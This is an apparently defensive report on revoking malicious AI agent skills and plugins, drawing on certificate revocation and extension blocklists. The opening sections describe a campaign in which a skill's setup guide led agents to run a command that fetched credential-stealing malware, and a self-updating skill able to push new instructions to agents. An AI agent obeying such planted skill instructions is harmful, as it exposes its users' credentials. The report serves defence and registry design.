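By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for these skills, but Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost credentials. Vercel counts installs rather than people, and Zenity Labs added up the figures for several skills that shared a repository and referred to one another, so the total may include the same person more than once. Some of the installs date from before 11 July. Even after that date, installing a skill did not mean that the agent had opened the guide and run the command.

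The attacker also uploaded two packages containing similar credential-stealing code to PyPI. Researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, although PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July. The skills remained available for 22 days after they turned malicious. Part of the reason may be that many people already scan new PyPI packages for suspicious code, while the skills contained a single command in a secondary document.

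Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the reported skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but users still had to delete installed copies, as TechRadar noted.

An agent following an old copy of the setup guide could still run the malware for as long as the attacker's server responded. Cloning the attacker's GitHub repository failed once GitHub had removed it, but the guide also gave agents a way to fetch the program directly from the attacker's server, which neither Vercel nor GitHub controlled. Zenity Labs therefore advised defenders to block the attacker's domains as well as look for the skills. It also advised them to change exposed credentials unless they could rule out that the malware had run.

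Some skills update themselves from outside the registry. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one for Moltbook, a social network for agents. Every few hours, the skill checks Moltbook's website for a new version and overwrites its own SKILL.md. They found no attack through it, but note that Moltbook's operator could send new instructions to the whole user base, which they put at 1.5 million. Removing such a skill from a registry would not stop the updates.

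### Copies that survive a takedown

Copies of a removed skill persist in other repositories, on sites that aggregate listings and on users' machines. Li and colleagues call this problem post-takedown replication and classify it as open, meaning they know of no available remedy, even one that would change the skill format.

Their evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. Citing the skills.sh campaign, they write that copies "remained" in all three places, but Zenity Labs says only that copies may remain there. They also treat the seven copies of the setup guide as separate locations, which would mean that removing one left the others reachable. According to Zenity Labs, all seven were folders in one repository, and removing that repository removed them all.

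Better evidence comes from the ClawHavoc period. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found four malicious skills in a GitHub repository outside ClawHub. One was named `clawhub`, and the others had names with short random endings like those in Koi's list. They may be copies that someone saved from ClawHub. ClawHub's moderators can hide listings on ClawHub but can't remove skills from someone else's repository.

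Another probable copy appeared on skills.sh. On 29 March 2026, almost two months after ClawHub began its cleanup, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026), an auditing service whose results appear on skills.sh, failed a skill named `clawhub`. Its instructions directed Windows users to download an archive from the same GitHub account that Koi had identified in February, and the archive had the same password. The audit doesn't show whether the download still worked or whether anyone installed the skill after the cleanup.

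Bae and Yagemann measured how many copies survive for Go, but none of these reports does the same. A registry could make such a count easier by publishing a permanent record of each takedown, as Bae and Yagemann propose for the Go proxy. A skill's record would need its name, the publisher's account, the digest of every affected version and the date of removal. Other registries could search their listings for these digests, but they would find only exact copies.

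Keeping a placeholder at the old address, as npm does, would also help users. Someone who returned to update a removed skill would find a warning instead of a missing page, which is easy to mistake for a technical fault.

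## How certificate systems distribute revocation status

A warning at a removed skill's old address reaches only people who go back there. Website certificates have the same problem on a larger scale. Hundreds of millions are valid at any one time. When one becomes unsafe, a warning has to reach every browser that might encounter the certificate, but for most of the web's history these warnings usually didn't get through.

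### What revoking a certificate does

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a name, such as a website's domain. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check that applicants control the domains they name. The website keeps the matching private key and uses it to prove its identity to browsers. Every certificate has a serial number and an expiry date.

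Someone who steals a website's private key can impersonate the website until its certificate expires. Getting a new certificate doesn't stop this, because the old one's signature is still valid and the thief can keep presenting it. The owner therefore asks the certificate authority to revoke the old certificate, and the authority publishes a signed notice that browsers should no longer accept it.

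Revoking a certificate does not change the certificate itself. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that the entry on the authority's list is the only record of the revocation, so deleting it would make the certificate valid again. Authorities must never delete an entry for this purpose, and can restore trust only by issuing a new certificate. Revoking a skill would not change its folder either, so a list of revoked skills would have to keep each entry for as long as copies of the skill might exist.

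Revocation works only if the owner requests it, the authority publishes it, and the browser fetches and obeys the notice. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) examined all three steps in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. Of about 5 million valid website certificates, they found 4,384 that gave no address where a browser could look up their status, so nobody could effectively revoke them. Every skill in the SKILL.md format also lacks such an address, so it can't be effectively revoked either.

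### Five ways to tell a browser

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which an authority lists the serial number of each certificate it has revoked, with the date and sometimes a reason. A browser downloads the list from an address in the certificate, looks for the certificate's serial number, and keeps the list until it expires. To check one website, the browser has to download revocations for many others. Authorities can split their lists to make them smaller, but in 2015 GoDaddy had 322 lists and its average certificate still pointed to one larger than 1 MB.

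The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check the status of a single certificate. The authority returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually in less than 1 KB. The page has to wait for that answer, and Mozilla's *CRLite* puts the median wait at 100 milliseconds. The query also reveals to the authority which site the user is about to visit. Browsers usually send it unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can read it.

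With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the signed answer about its certificate and sends both to the browser. This avoids the extra connection and keeps the visit private. But the site's operator has to switch stapling on, and a thief impersonating the site can leave the answer out, which sends the browser back to a list or a live query. If the authority marks a certificate "must-staple", browsers that support the mark refuse the certificate without a stapled answer. Even then, the thief can reuse an old "good" answer until it expires.

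A browser maker can also collect revocations itself and send them to every copy of its browser in advance. Google has done this for Chrome since 2013 with CRLSets. The browser checks its local copy, so the check adds no network delay and doesn't reveal which sites the user visits. To keep the download small, Google includes only a fraction of all revocations. Firefox uses a compressed set called CRLite, which covers nearly all of them.

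The last method is to issue certificates that expire within days. A thief can then use a stolen key only until the certificate expires, even if no browser checks for revocation. The site needs software that obtains a new certificate every few days, and if that software breaks, visitors see an error. A thief who still controls the server can also steal each new key.

The table below compares the methods. The cache times for lists and live queries are 2017 medians from *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues), and the figures for pushed sets are Mozilla's from August 2025.

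| Method | Delay after publication | Download | Who learns of the visit | If status is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the cached list expires, typically 7 days | 51 KB for the median certificate in 2015, up to 76 MB | Authority sees only which list the browser fetched | Most browsers accepted the certificate |
| Live OCSP query | Until the cached answer expires, typically 4 days | About 1 KB per query | Authority and network observers | Most browsers accepted the certificate |
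| Stapled answer | Until the answer expires | About 1 KB, sent with the certificate | Nobody new | Browser tries another method, or refuses a must-staple certificate |
| Chrome's CRLSet | About 1 to 2 days | 600 kB, updated daily | Nobody | Revocations outside the set go unnoticed |
| Firefox's CRLite | About 12 hours | 300 kB a day | Nobody | Browser keeps using its last set |
| Short-lived certificate | Until expiry, a few days | None | Nobody | Browser refuses the expired certificate |

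Cache times vary widely between authorities. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which 95 per cent of revocation lists expired in under 24 hours, whereas the median in the table is seven days. Either way, a certificate with a six-day lifetime isn't much worse than a live query, since a browser could legitimately reuse a "good" answer for several days.

### Why browsers failed open

A browser that can't get a certificate's revocation status has to either accept or refuse the certificate. The certificate standard defines the status as "undetermined" in this case but doesn't specify what the browser should do.

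Browser makers mostly chose to accept a certificate when the browser couldn't check its status. An authority's server might be down, or a hotel network might block it, and refusing the certificate would then make a safe website unreachable. A user who saw the page load in another browser would conclude that this one was broken. Some makers also argued that refusing would turn the status servers into single points of failure and attractive targets, since knocking one out would take down every site that depended on it. Liu and colleagues reply that authorities can spread copies of their lists and answers across many servers, as large websites do with their pages.

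Failing open handles ordinary breakdowns but not an attacker who controls the connection. Suppose a thief has a bank's private key and runs the wireless network in a café. When a customer opens the bank's site, the thief redirects the connection to a fake copy and presents the bank's revoked certificate. The browser sends an OCSP query over the same network, and the thief discards it. The browser waits, gives up and accepts the certificate.

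To use a stolen certificate, a thief generally has to get between the user and the real site, and someone in that position can often block the status query too. But an attacker who has redirected only the bank's domain, from somewhere else on the internet, may have no control over the customer's connection to the certificate authority, in which case the check would work.

Some browser developers concluded from this that live checks added delay but no security, and sent out partial sets of revocations instead. Liu and colleagues argued that browsers should refuse certificates whose status is unavailable, which would warn users and push authorities to run more reliable servers. Developers of agent clients face the same choice if their clients query a registry before loading an extension, though refusing to load a skill may be less disruptive than refusing to open a bank's website.

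### What browsers did in 2015

Liu and colleagues collected certificates from 74 internet scans between October 2013 and March 2015. They downloaded 2,800 revocation lists daily for the last six months of that period. More than 8 per cent of the unexpired certificates had been revoked. Most of those revocations followed Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014 that let attackers read private keys from web servers. Before Heartbleed, the share was just over 1 per cent.

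Even 8 per cent was too low, since an earlier study cited in the same paper found that a month after the disclosure, only about 13 per cent of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites an estimate by the network company Cloudflare that distributing the revocations that did occur added $400,000 to one certificate authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

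Half of the revocation lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but small lists cover few certificates. Weighted by certificate, the median list size was 51 KB. The largest list, from Apple, held over 2.6 million entries and took up 76 MB. Stapling would have avoided these downloads, but only about 3 per cent of certificates were served only by servers that supported it. That figure is probably somewhat low, because some servers don't send a stapled response until they have had time to fetch one.

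Liu and colleagues created their own certificate authority, set each browser to trust it, and ran 244 test cases on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The cases covered different revoked certificates and failures. No browser passed in its default settings. Desktop versions of Internet Explorer made the most checks, and version 11 was the only browser that consistently rejected a website's own certificate when the certificate's status was unavailable. Firefox ignored revocation lists, and Chrome made most of its live checks only for extended validation certificates, for which the authority also verifies the organisation's identity.

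Liu and colleagues found that none of the mobile browsers they tested checked whether certificates had been revoked. On Android, both browsers requested a stapled response and then ignored it, even when it showed that the certificate was revoked. The researchers believe that mobile browser makers skipped the checks deliberately to save bandwidth, but stapled responses would have required no extra connection.

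Only 41,105 of the 11.46 million revocations on certificate revocation lists, or about 0.35 per cent, ever appeared in Chrome's CRLSets. Coverage was better but still poor for the thousand most visited domains, where CRLSets included 41 of 392 revoked certificates. New entries usually appeared within two days of the certificate authority's notice. Google removed some entries too early, when the median certificate still had 187 days left before it expired.

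Browsers have changed considerably since these measurements of the web in 2015, but the results show that publishing revocations protects nobody if clients don't check them. An agent client that downloads a list of revoked skills but never compares it with the installed folders would repeat Android's mistake with stapling.

### Fitting millions of revocations into a small file

CRLite began with the observation that a browser needs only a yes-or-no answer for each certificate it encounters, not a readable list of revoked certificates. A Bloom filter can provide these answers in very little space, though a few may be wrong.

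A Bloom filter is a row of *m* bits, all initially 0. To add an item, a program runs it through *k* hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To look up an item, the program checks the same *k* positions. If any of them is 0, the item is definitely not in the filter. If all are 1, the item is probably there, but other items may have set those bits by coincidence. After *r* items, the chance of such a false alarm is approximately

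*p* ≈ (1 − e^(−*rk*/*m*))^*k*

With the best choice of *k*, the filter needs about 1.44 × *r* × log₂(1/*p*) bits. A filter with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate takes about 9.6 bits per item, however long the items are.

This filter alone is unsuitable for revocation because a browser would reject 1 per cent of websites with valid certificates. Larisch and colleagues solve the problem with a filter cascade, a stack of filters in which each corrects the errors of the one above.

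As an illustration, take 100,000 certificates of which 1,000 are revoked, and give every filter a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.) The program that builds the cascade puts the 1,000 revoked certificates into filter 1 and then looks up all 99,000 valid ones. About 990 of them match by coincidence, so it stores those 990 in filter 2. But about 10 of the revoked certificates match filter 2 by coincidence, so it stores those in filter 3, and so on:

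| Filter | Items stored | Items the builder tests against it | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 revoked | 99,000 valid | 990 |
| 2 | 990 valid | 1,000 revoked | 10 |
| 3 | 10 revoked | 990 valid | 9.9 |
| 4 | About 10 valid | 10 revoked | 0.1 |

About nine times out of ten, filter 4 has no false matches and the cascade ends there. The browser checks a certificate against each filter in turn and stops at the first one it doesn't match. The certificate is valid if that is filter 1 or 3 and revoked if it is filter 2 or 4. A certificate that matches all four is valid, because filter 4 stores valid ones. The cascade gives the right answer for every certificate the builder tested.

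The four filters take up about 2.4 kB. An ordinary revocation list with the same 1,000 entries would take about 38 kB, based on the average of 38 bytes per entry that Liu and colleagues measured. Larisch and colleagues show that a stricter first filter and looser later ones save more space. They recommend a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2 for every filter after the first, which reduces the total in this example to about 1.7 kB. No method that treats every set of 1,000 revocations as equally likely can average less than about 1.0 kB.

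The cascade is exact only for certificates in the builder's data. To find the 990 false alarms, the builder has to test every valid certificate. If it missed one, that certificate would have about a 1 per cent chance of matching filter 1. The browser would then treat it as revoked, because filter 2 would almost certainly not match it. A revoked certificate missing from the data would be accepted about 99 per cent of the time.

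The web has a nearly complete list of certificates because authorities record the ones they issue in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. Outsiders can detect if an entry is deleted or altered. Larisch and colleagues combined one such log with scans of the internet to collect 30 million valid certificates, 12.7 million of them revoked. Their cascade was 10 MB, with daily updates averaging 580 KB. They also proposed publishing the data behind each cascade, so that outsiders could detect whether its builder had wrongly added or omitted a certificate. Google doesn't publish its method for choosing CRLSet entries, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

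### How Clubcards made the sets practical

As the web grew, so did Mozilla's cascade, which reached about 18 MB by mid-2024. Users in Mozilla's trials had to download about 26 MB every ten days, and the size of these downloads was one reason Mozilla had not enabled CRLite for everyone. Schanck, who works on CRLite at Mozilla, replaced the cascade with a data structure called a Clubcard.

A Clubcard has only two layers. The top layer is a filter that lets through all the revoked certificates and roughly the same number of valid ones. The bottom layer stores one bit for each certificate that gets through, to record whether it is revoked. Both layers are sets of linear equations rather than rows of marked positions, which makes them more compact. In the example with 1,000 revocations, the two layers would take about 1.1 kB.

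The larger saving comes from dividing certificates into groups. Authorities differ greatly in how often they revoke, and a group that is almost entirely valid takes little space to describe. The minimum size for a group of *n* certificates with *r* revoked is roughly *n* × *H*(*r*/*n*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). *H* is 0 when all or none of the group is revoked, and peaks at 1 when half is. If all 1,000 revocations in the example came from one authority with 10,000 certificates, the minimum would fall from about 1.0 kB to about 0.6 kB, because the other authorities' certificates would need hardly any data.

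On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's system had 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. The Clubcard for them was 7.0 MB, which is less than one byte per revocation and 10.9 per cent above the minimum size for its grouping. Between full downloads, Firefox fetches small updates that contain only new revocations. Mozilla can save bandwidth by delivering revocations more slowly. Schanck estimates that each user downloads 493 kB a day with updates every 6 hours, and 150 kB a day with updates every 48 hours and correspondingly rarer full downloads.

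A sudden mass revocation could still make the file much larger. Schanck considers an authority with 180 million certificates and a normal revocation rate of 0.1 per cent. The formula above gives a minimum of 257 kB to describe those revocations. If a fault forced the authority to revoke a random half of its certificates, the minimum would rise to 22.5 MB. If the fault affected only certificates issued in one week, grouping by expiry date would keep the file small, because each affected group would be almost entirely revoked.

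Clubcards also handle certificates that the builder hasn't seen. Each Clubcard lists the periods it covers in each transparency log, and a certificate normally contains signed timestamps from the logs. If none of the timestamps falls in a covered period, the browser doesn't use the set to determine the certificate's status. In tests with Firefox Nightly, a pre-release version of the browser, CRLite handled about 93 per cent of revocation checks. Another 5 per cent concerned certificates outside the set, probably because they were new or came from private authorities, and 2 per cent came from users who had not downloaded any set.

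### The web in 2025 and 2026

Mozilla tried the new version of CRLite in Firefox 135 and 136 before the full desktop release in Firefox 137. Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* (2025) dates that release to 1 April 2025. By August, Mozilla reported that users downloaded a 4 MB set every 45 days and updates every 12 hours, averaging 300 kB a day. The set had shrunk from 7 MB partly because the number of revocations had roughly halved, to four million. An entry in Mozilla's bug tracker describes a later release for Android.

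Mozilla also found that the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as CRLite took over most checks. Firefox 142 stopped sending live OCSP queries for domain-validated certificates, the ordinary kind for which the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. This protects users' privacy, but Firefox no longer does a live check on domain-validated certificates that CRLite does not cover.

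Mozilla describes Firefox as the only browser with fast, private and comprehensive revocation checking. By its count, Chrome's CRLSet contains about 35,000 of the four million revocations, roughly 1 per cent. That percentage may understate Chrome's protection, because in 2024 Google began adding certificates whose owners had reported a stolen key, the most dangerous kind of revocation. Schanck counted 28,575 such certificates on 16 October 2024, and that day's CRLSet had 28,669 entries, so it may have contained most of them. Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably identify the dangerous revocations, since about half have no stated reason and some owners may not want to admit that their key was stolen.

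Certificate authorities are also dropping live queries. Industry rules no longer require them to support OCSP, and Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, ended its OCSP service in 2025. During the transition, a user reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that current versions of Firefox on desktop and Android accepted revoked Let's Encrypt certificates. This is only one user's report, but it has a plausible explanation. The certificates no longer offered OCSP, and the user's browser, which was not yet enforcing CRLite, accepted certificates it could not check. A registry could create the same gap if it closes its old revocation channel before clients have switched to the new one.

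Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. The maximum was 825 days when Helme wrote about Mozilla's early trials in *CRLite finally a fix for broken revocation*, and it then fell to 398 days. In 2025 certificate authorities and browser makers agreed to cut it to 200 days from March 2026 and 47 days from March 2029. Let's Encrypt has introduced certificates that last about six days. Shorter lifetimes reduce the size of revocation sets because a browser can discard a revocation once the certificate has expired.

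### When the signed item is software

Certificates for signing software work differently and are closer to what agent extensions would need. A developer uses one to sign a program, and Windows checks the signature to confirm who published the program and that nobody has altered it. Malware with a valid signature can get past some antivirus products and some of Windows' own warnings, so criminals steal signing keys or buy certificates on black markets.

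Programs stay in use long after their signing certificates expire. To avoid signing every old program again, a developer can have an independent service add a trusted timestamp, which proves that the program was signed while the certificate was valid. Windows then continues to accept the program after the certificate expires. Because it also continues to accept timestamped malware, a certificate authority has to be able to revoke expired certificates and keep those revocations available indefinitely.

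The authority must also choose a date from which the revocation applies. Only programs timestamped before that date stay valid. Suppose a certificate is issued in January, a thief signs malware with it in March, and an antivirus company discovers the malware in June. A revocation dated June leaves the March malware valid. A revocation dated just before the theft stops the malware and spares the developer's programs from January and February, but someone has to work out when the theft happened. A revocation dated January, known as a hard revocation, stops everything signed with the certificate, including the developer's own programs. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) identified the problem of timestamped malware surviving revocation and proposed hard revocations as a remedy.

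Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, measured how well the system worked for Windows. Signing certificates have no public log comparable to Certificate Transparency, so the researchers couldn't get a complete list. They assembled 145,582 certificates, many from programs that the security company Symantec had collected.

Discovering compromised certificates was the weakest step. Kim and colleagues estimated the total number with a method biologists use to count animals, which compares how many appear in both of two samples. The estimate suggested that even a large antivirus company saw only about 36.5 per cent of them. When authorities did revoke a certificate, they did so an average of 171.4 days after the signed malware first appeared. Authorities aren't responsible for all of that delay, since they can't act on malware that nobody has reported. Their rules gave them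 seven days after a report to revoke a certificate, unless the owner had a good reason for delay.

Authorities also set the wrong revocation date for 62 certificates, which left the signatures on 402 pieces of malware valid after the revocation. The 62 were a small share of the certificates studied, but anyone who relied on the published revocations would have assumed the malware no longer worked.

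Revocation notices often failed to reach users. Kim and colleagues found 788 certificates that gave no address for a revocation list or an OCSP server, and 19 that were listed as revoked but that the OCSP server still reported as valid. Authorities had also removed 278 certificates from their revocation lists, in some cases because the certificates had expired. Removing expired certificates is normal on the web, but in code signing it can make the signatures on timestamped malware valid again, a danger APNIC warns about.

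A registry that signs skills would face the same choice of revocation date after a hijack. If it isn't sure when the takeover began, an earlier date is safer, because reinstalling a sound skill is easier than recovering stolen credentials.

### Where the comparison with extensions fails

Certificates are unusually easy to list because an authority gives each one a serial number and public logs record nearly all of them. Skills have no serial numbers, and anyone can create a new skill by editing a file, often in a private repository outside any registry. A CRLite-style set would therefore give wrong results for some private skills unless clients could recognise which skills it covered.

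Revoked extensions are still few enough to distribute as a plain list. At 32 bytes per digest, a common size, a list of the 1,184 malicious packages that Antiy counted on ClawHub would take up about 38 kB. If such lists grew too large, a client could check skills against a single Bloom filter and consult the full list only when one matched, a method Liu and colleagues suggested for Chrome. This wouldn't require a complete list of sound skills, but a client that couldn't reach the full revocation list would again have to decide whether to trust the matching skill.

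A certificate also establishes much less than users need to know about an extension. It identifies who controls a domain or signed a file, and an authority can usually revoke it for a definite reason, such as a stolen key. A skill may come from its named author and still contain instructions to upload the user's passwords. Deciding whether to revoke a skill means judging what it does, and people and programs often disagree about that, as with the ClawHub scanners.

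Certificate and skill revocation differ most in what happens after the client learns of a revocation. A browser refuses the next connection to the fake site, so the thief can no longer use the certificate against that user, although any password the user already typed there remains stolen. Refusing to load a skill again does much less for an agent's user, because the skill's instructions may remain in an open conversation and any cloud token its script copied may still work.

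## Disabling copies already installed

A browser or code editor keeps a record of the extensions installed in it, so its vendor can disable a copy that the user installed months ago, as well as block new downloads.

The vendor adds the extension to a blocklist, usually by its identifier and the affected versions. Each user's client downloads the list on a schedule and checks that it came from the vendor. The client then disables or deletes any installed extension that matches an entry and notifies the user. If the client never fetches the list, or the installed copy has a different identifier, the extension keeps running.

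### Browser and editor blocklists

Mozilla signs every extension that the ordinary release of Firefox will install, even those distributed outside Mozilla's catalogue. It so has a nearly complete list of these extensions and can compress its blocklist with the same kind of filter cascade that CRLite first used. Firefox fetches a signed copy of the blocklist about once a day.

Mozilla can block an extension in two ways. A hard block disables it and gives the user no button to turn it back on. A soft block also disables it, but the user can re-enable it after seeing a warning. Mozilla reserves hard blocks for serious cases such as malware. Neither kind deletes the extension's files, so Mozilla can undo a mistaken block by removing the blocklist entry.

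Chrome's response depends on why an extension is no longer in the Chrome Web Store. Since version 117, released in 2023, Chrome has warned users if the developer withdrew an installed extension, if Google removed it for breaking store policy, or if Google marked it as malware. Chrome automatically disables only the malware. An extension that Google removed for another violation, for example because it collected more data than its developer disclosed, keeps working for users who ignore the warning.

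Microsoft's Visual Studio Code goes furthest in disabling installed copies. When Microsoft confirms an extension is malicious, it removes the extension from its marketplace and adds it to a blocklist. The editor then uninstalls any copy it finds.

There is little evidence on how long removed browser extensions stay on users' machines. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found that extensions containing malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days. That figure measures the time before takedown, and store data doesn't show when copies are removed from users' computers.

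In *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2022) followed millions of Android users whose security app could warn them about harmful apps but not remove them. The harmful apps stayed on the phones for an average of about 24 days after detection. Extension users may react faster or slower, but if a client only displays a warning, many of them will probably do nothing for weeks.

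### Claude Code's flag for delisted plugins

Claude Code installs plugins from marketplaces, catalogues that anyone can publish as a `marketplace.json` file. SchemaStore (2026), a public collection of descriptions of configuration files, lists an optional setting for this file, `forceRemoveDeletedPlugins`. If a marketplace's owner sets it to true, Claude Code automatically uninstalls any plugin the owner later removes from the catalogue and flags the removal to users.

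The schema, generated on 23 April 2026, gives no default for this setting, although it does for some others. A marketplace that omits the setting presumably gets no forced removal. The setting covers a whole marketplace, so an owner can't turn it on for just one dangerous plugin. It also gives Anthropic no power over marketplaces that other people run. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* doesn't list it among the file's optional fields, so owners should test it before they rely on it.

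The schema doesn't specify when the uninstallation happens either. Claude Code can't detect that a plugin has been delisted until it refreshes its copy of the catalogue, so the removal probably follows the update schedule. Suppose an owner delists a malicious plugin at 9 a.m., and a user with automatic updates starts a session at 10 a.m. Any hook the plugin has set for the start of a session runs immediately. Claude Code checks for updates only after the session has started, with a random delay of up to ten minutes. Even after an update, the running session keeps the version it loaded until the user reloads plugins or starts another session, so the malicious plugin stays active for at least part of the 10 a.m. session.

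Many users would wait much longer. According to Anthropic, automatic updates are on by default for most of its official marketplaces but off for third-party ones. They are also off by default for the community marketplace, where Anthropic lists plugins by outside developers after automated screening. If users never refresh a marketplace that has automatic updates off, the plugin stays installed.

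Replacing the malicious code with a clean version can fail too. If the owner has given the plugin a fixed version number and forgets to change it, Claude Code detects no update and keeps the cached copy.

Anthropic documents a gentler way to retire a plugin. The owner lists its name under `renames` with the value `null`. The next time the user starts Claude Code, it deletes the setting that enabled the plugin and reports that the marketplace removed it. Without this entry, the user sees a `plugin-not-found` error, which looks like a technical fault. The entry works only in version 2.1.193 or later. The notice Anthropic describes doesn't include a reason for the removal, so it wouldn't prompt a user whose keys the plugin had stolen to change them. Anthropic tells owners to keep old entries indefinitely, because someone may still have the old name in their settings.

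Anthropic's guides to installing and publishing plugins do not describe a central list of malicious plugins that every copy of Claude Code checks. The closest equivalent protects only against impersonation. It is a list of reserved marketplace names, such as `anthropic-plugins`, that outsiders may not use. Claude Code checks this list each time it loads a marketplace. If Anthropic reserves a name that an outsider already uses, that marketplace stops loading, even if the user accepted it earlier. Before version 2.1.205, it would have kept working.

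### What an employer can switch off

Employers have more direct controls. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes settings that an organisation sends to every developer's machine, where they override nearly everything users and projects choose. An administrator can use them to turn off a plugin by name. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic's servers can deliver these settings. Clients then fetch them at sign-in and, according to Anthropic, every hour during active sessions.

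Administrators can also allow or block whole marketplaces. Claude Code applies these rules when a user adds a marketplace and at each install, update or refresh from it. If the user added the marketplace before the rule existed, Claude Code blocks further installs and updates, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the rule affects plugins already installed.

Blocking a marketplace could delay a revocation. If the marketplace's owner later delists the malicious plugin with forced removal turned on, a client that won't refresh the catalogue may never receive the delisting. An administrator should therefore turn off the plugin as well as block its source.

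A second set of controls covers plugins that an organisation distributes through its Claude account. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* explains that an administrator can mark a plugin "Not available", which hides it from members from their next session or plugin refresh. But a group's setting overrides the organisation-wide one. If the engineering group has the plugin set to "Installed by default", the engineers keep it even after an administrator marks it "Not available" for the whole organisation. Someone who belongs to two groups gets the more permissive setting. Anthropic says it did not design groups as a security boundary.

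Deleting the plugin from the organisation's marketplace avoids the problem with groups but can be slow. If the marketplace copies its contents from a GitHub repository, someone has to delete the plugin there and then synchronise the marketplace, which can take up to 30 minutes. If the synchronisation fails, members keep the last version they had. Anthropic's guide is inconsistent about whether a direct change to the repository starts a synchronisation automatically, so an administrator in a hurry should start one by hand.

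The same settings page lists the organisation's skills and plugins, including those that members made for themselves, and shows how many people used each in the past 30 days. An investigator can use these counts to quickly estimate how many people a bad plugin could have affected. As a last resort, the organisation can turn off skills for all its members, but this removes every skill and plugin that had synchronised from members' accounts to Claude Code, including the good ones.

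### Other agent clients

GitHub offers employers a similar control for Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub's *About enterprise-managed plugin standards* describes how an administrator lists required and blocked plugins in a file, which each supported client reads when the user signs in. A project's repository can turn plugins on by default, except blocked ones. Users with an older client have to upgrade before the policy works. GitHub doesn't describe a way for a marketplace owner to uninstall a delisted plugin, and the policy doesn't cover people outside the employer's Copilot plan.

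The coding agent Devin has separate plugin settings for individuals, organisations and enterprises. Administrators can change the settings at their own level, but if a repository's configuration file declares a plugin, someone has to edit that file to disable it. The description of these levels that Devin's makers provide doesn't include a way to remove a malicious plugin for all customers at once.

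Removal can be awkward even for users who want it. In *No way to delete a personal marketplace from the UI*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports adding a marketplace through the menus but having to type a command to delete it. This is one user's report, but someone responding to a security warning might easily not know the command.

| Program | Who can act | Effect on an installed copy | When it takes effect |
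|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Mozilla | Disables it; the user can reverse a soft block | After the next list download, about daily |
| Chrome | Google | Disables malware; only warns about other removals | After the browser learns of the change |
| Visual Studio Code | Microsoft | Uninstalls it | After the editor fetches the list |
| Claude Code, forced removal | Marketplace owner | Uninstalls it and flags the removal | Undocumented, probably after a catalogue refresh |
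| Claude Code, managed settings | Employer | Turns off a named plugin | Server settings arrive at sign-in and hourly |
| GitHub Copilot | Employer | Disables a blocked plugin | At sign-in |
| Devin | Administrator at each level | No vendor-wide removal described | Not applicable |

In each browser and in Visual Studio Code, one company can disable a malicious extension for all users. In the agent clients, that power mostly belongs to employers and marketplace owners. Someone who uses an agent at home, with plugins from a neglected third-party marketplace, may have nobody to disable a malicious plugin for them.

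### Copies that a blocklist misses

A skill that a user copied into a folder by hand belongs to no marketplace, so forced removal doesn't work on it. Plugins can be installed this way too. Claude Code loads a folder in the skills directory as a plugin if it contains a plugin's description file, and Anthropic notes that there is no uninstall step. The user has to delete the folder or disable the plugin by name. A client could find unaltered copies by comparing their digests with a blocklist.

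Everyone who clones a project also gets the plugins committed to its repository, although Claude Code loads them only after the user marks the folder as trusted. If a maintainer deletes a plugin from the main branch, it remains in forks, in older branches and in the folders of colleagues who haven't fetched the change. Merging an old branch later may bring it back.

Several editors based on Visual Studio Code get their extensions from another registry, Open VSX, so an entry in Microsoft's blocklist doesn't by itself protect their users. These editors need a blocklist that covers Open VSX.

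An offline machine can't fetch a new list. It can keep using the last one, as Firefox does, but that list won't include anything discovered since. Similarly, if a user signs out of the Claude account that supplied a marketplace, the marketplace appears empty, but Anthropic says plugins already installed from it keep loading.

Companies often run agents in containers, which are packaged copies of a working system that start afresh for each job. An administrator can build plugins into the package in a read-only folder. Claude Code doesn't update plugins there automatically, and it restores the folder's marketplaces at every start. A user can disable a malicious plugin in the folder, but removing it permanently requires rebuilding the package, because each new container otherwise starts with the plugin included.

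Uninstalling a plugin can leave its dependencies installed. Claude Code installs any other plugins that a plugin requires, but when the user uninstalls that plugin, the others stay in place until the user runs a separate clean-up command. Malicious code in a dependency can therefore remain after the user uninstalls the plugin they recognise.

Disabling an extension may not stop what it has already started. In Claude Code, for example, a plugin's monitors keep running until the session ends, even if the user disables the plugin mid-session.

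### The dispute over remote off-switches

A list that can disable software on every user's machine is a tempting target for attackers. Someone who took control of it could turn off thousands of extensions, including ones that protect people. For example, Anthropic's official marketplace offers a plugin that checks each change Claude makes to a program for common security flaws, and an attacker might want to disable a plugin like that first.

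Honest mistakes can be just as disruptive. In February 2025, Microsoft removed two colour themes for Visual Studio Code, with about nine million installs between them, after researchers reported suspicious code. The editor uninstalled them from users' machines. Microsoft later concluded that it had flagged them wrongly, apologised and restored the publisher's account. In May 2019, Firefox disabled nearly all its users' extensions, though nobody had chosen to block them, because a certificate used to verify their signatures had expired.

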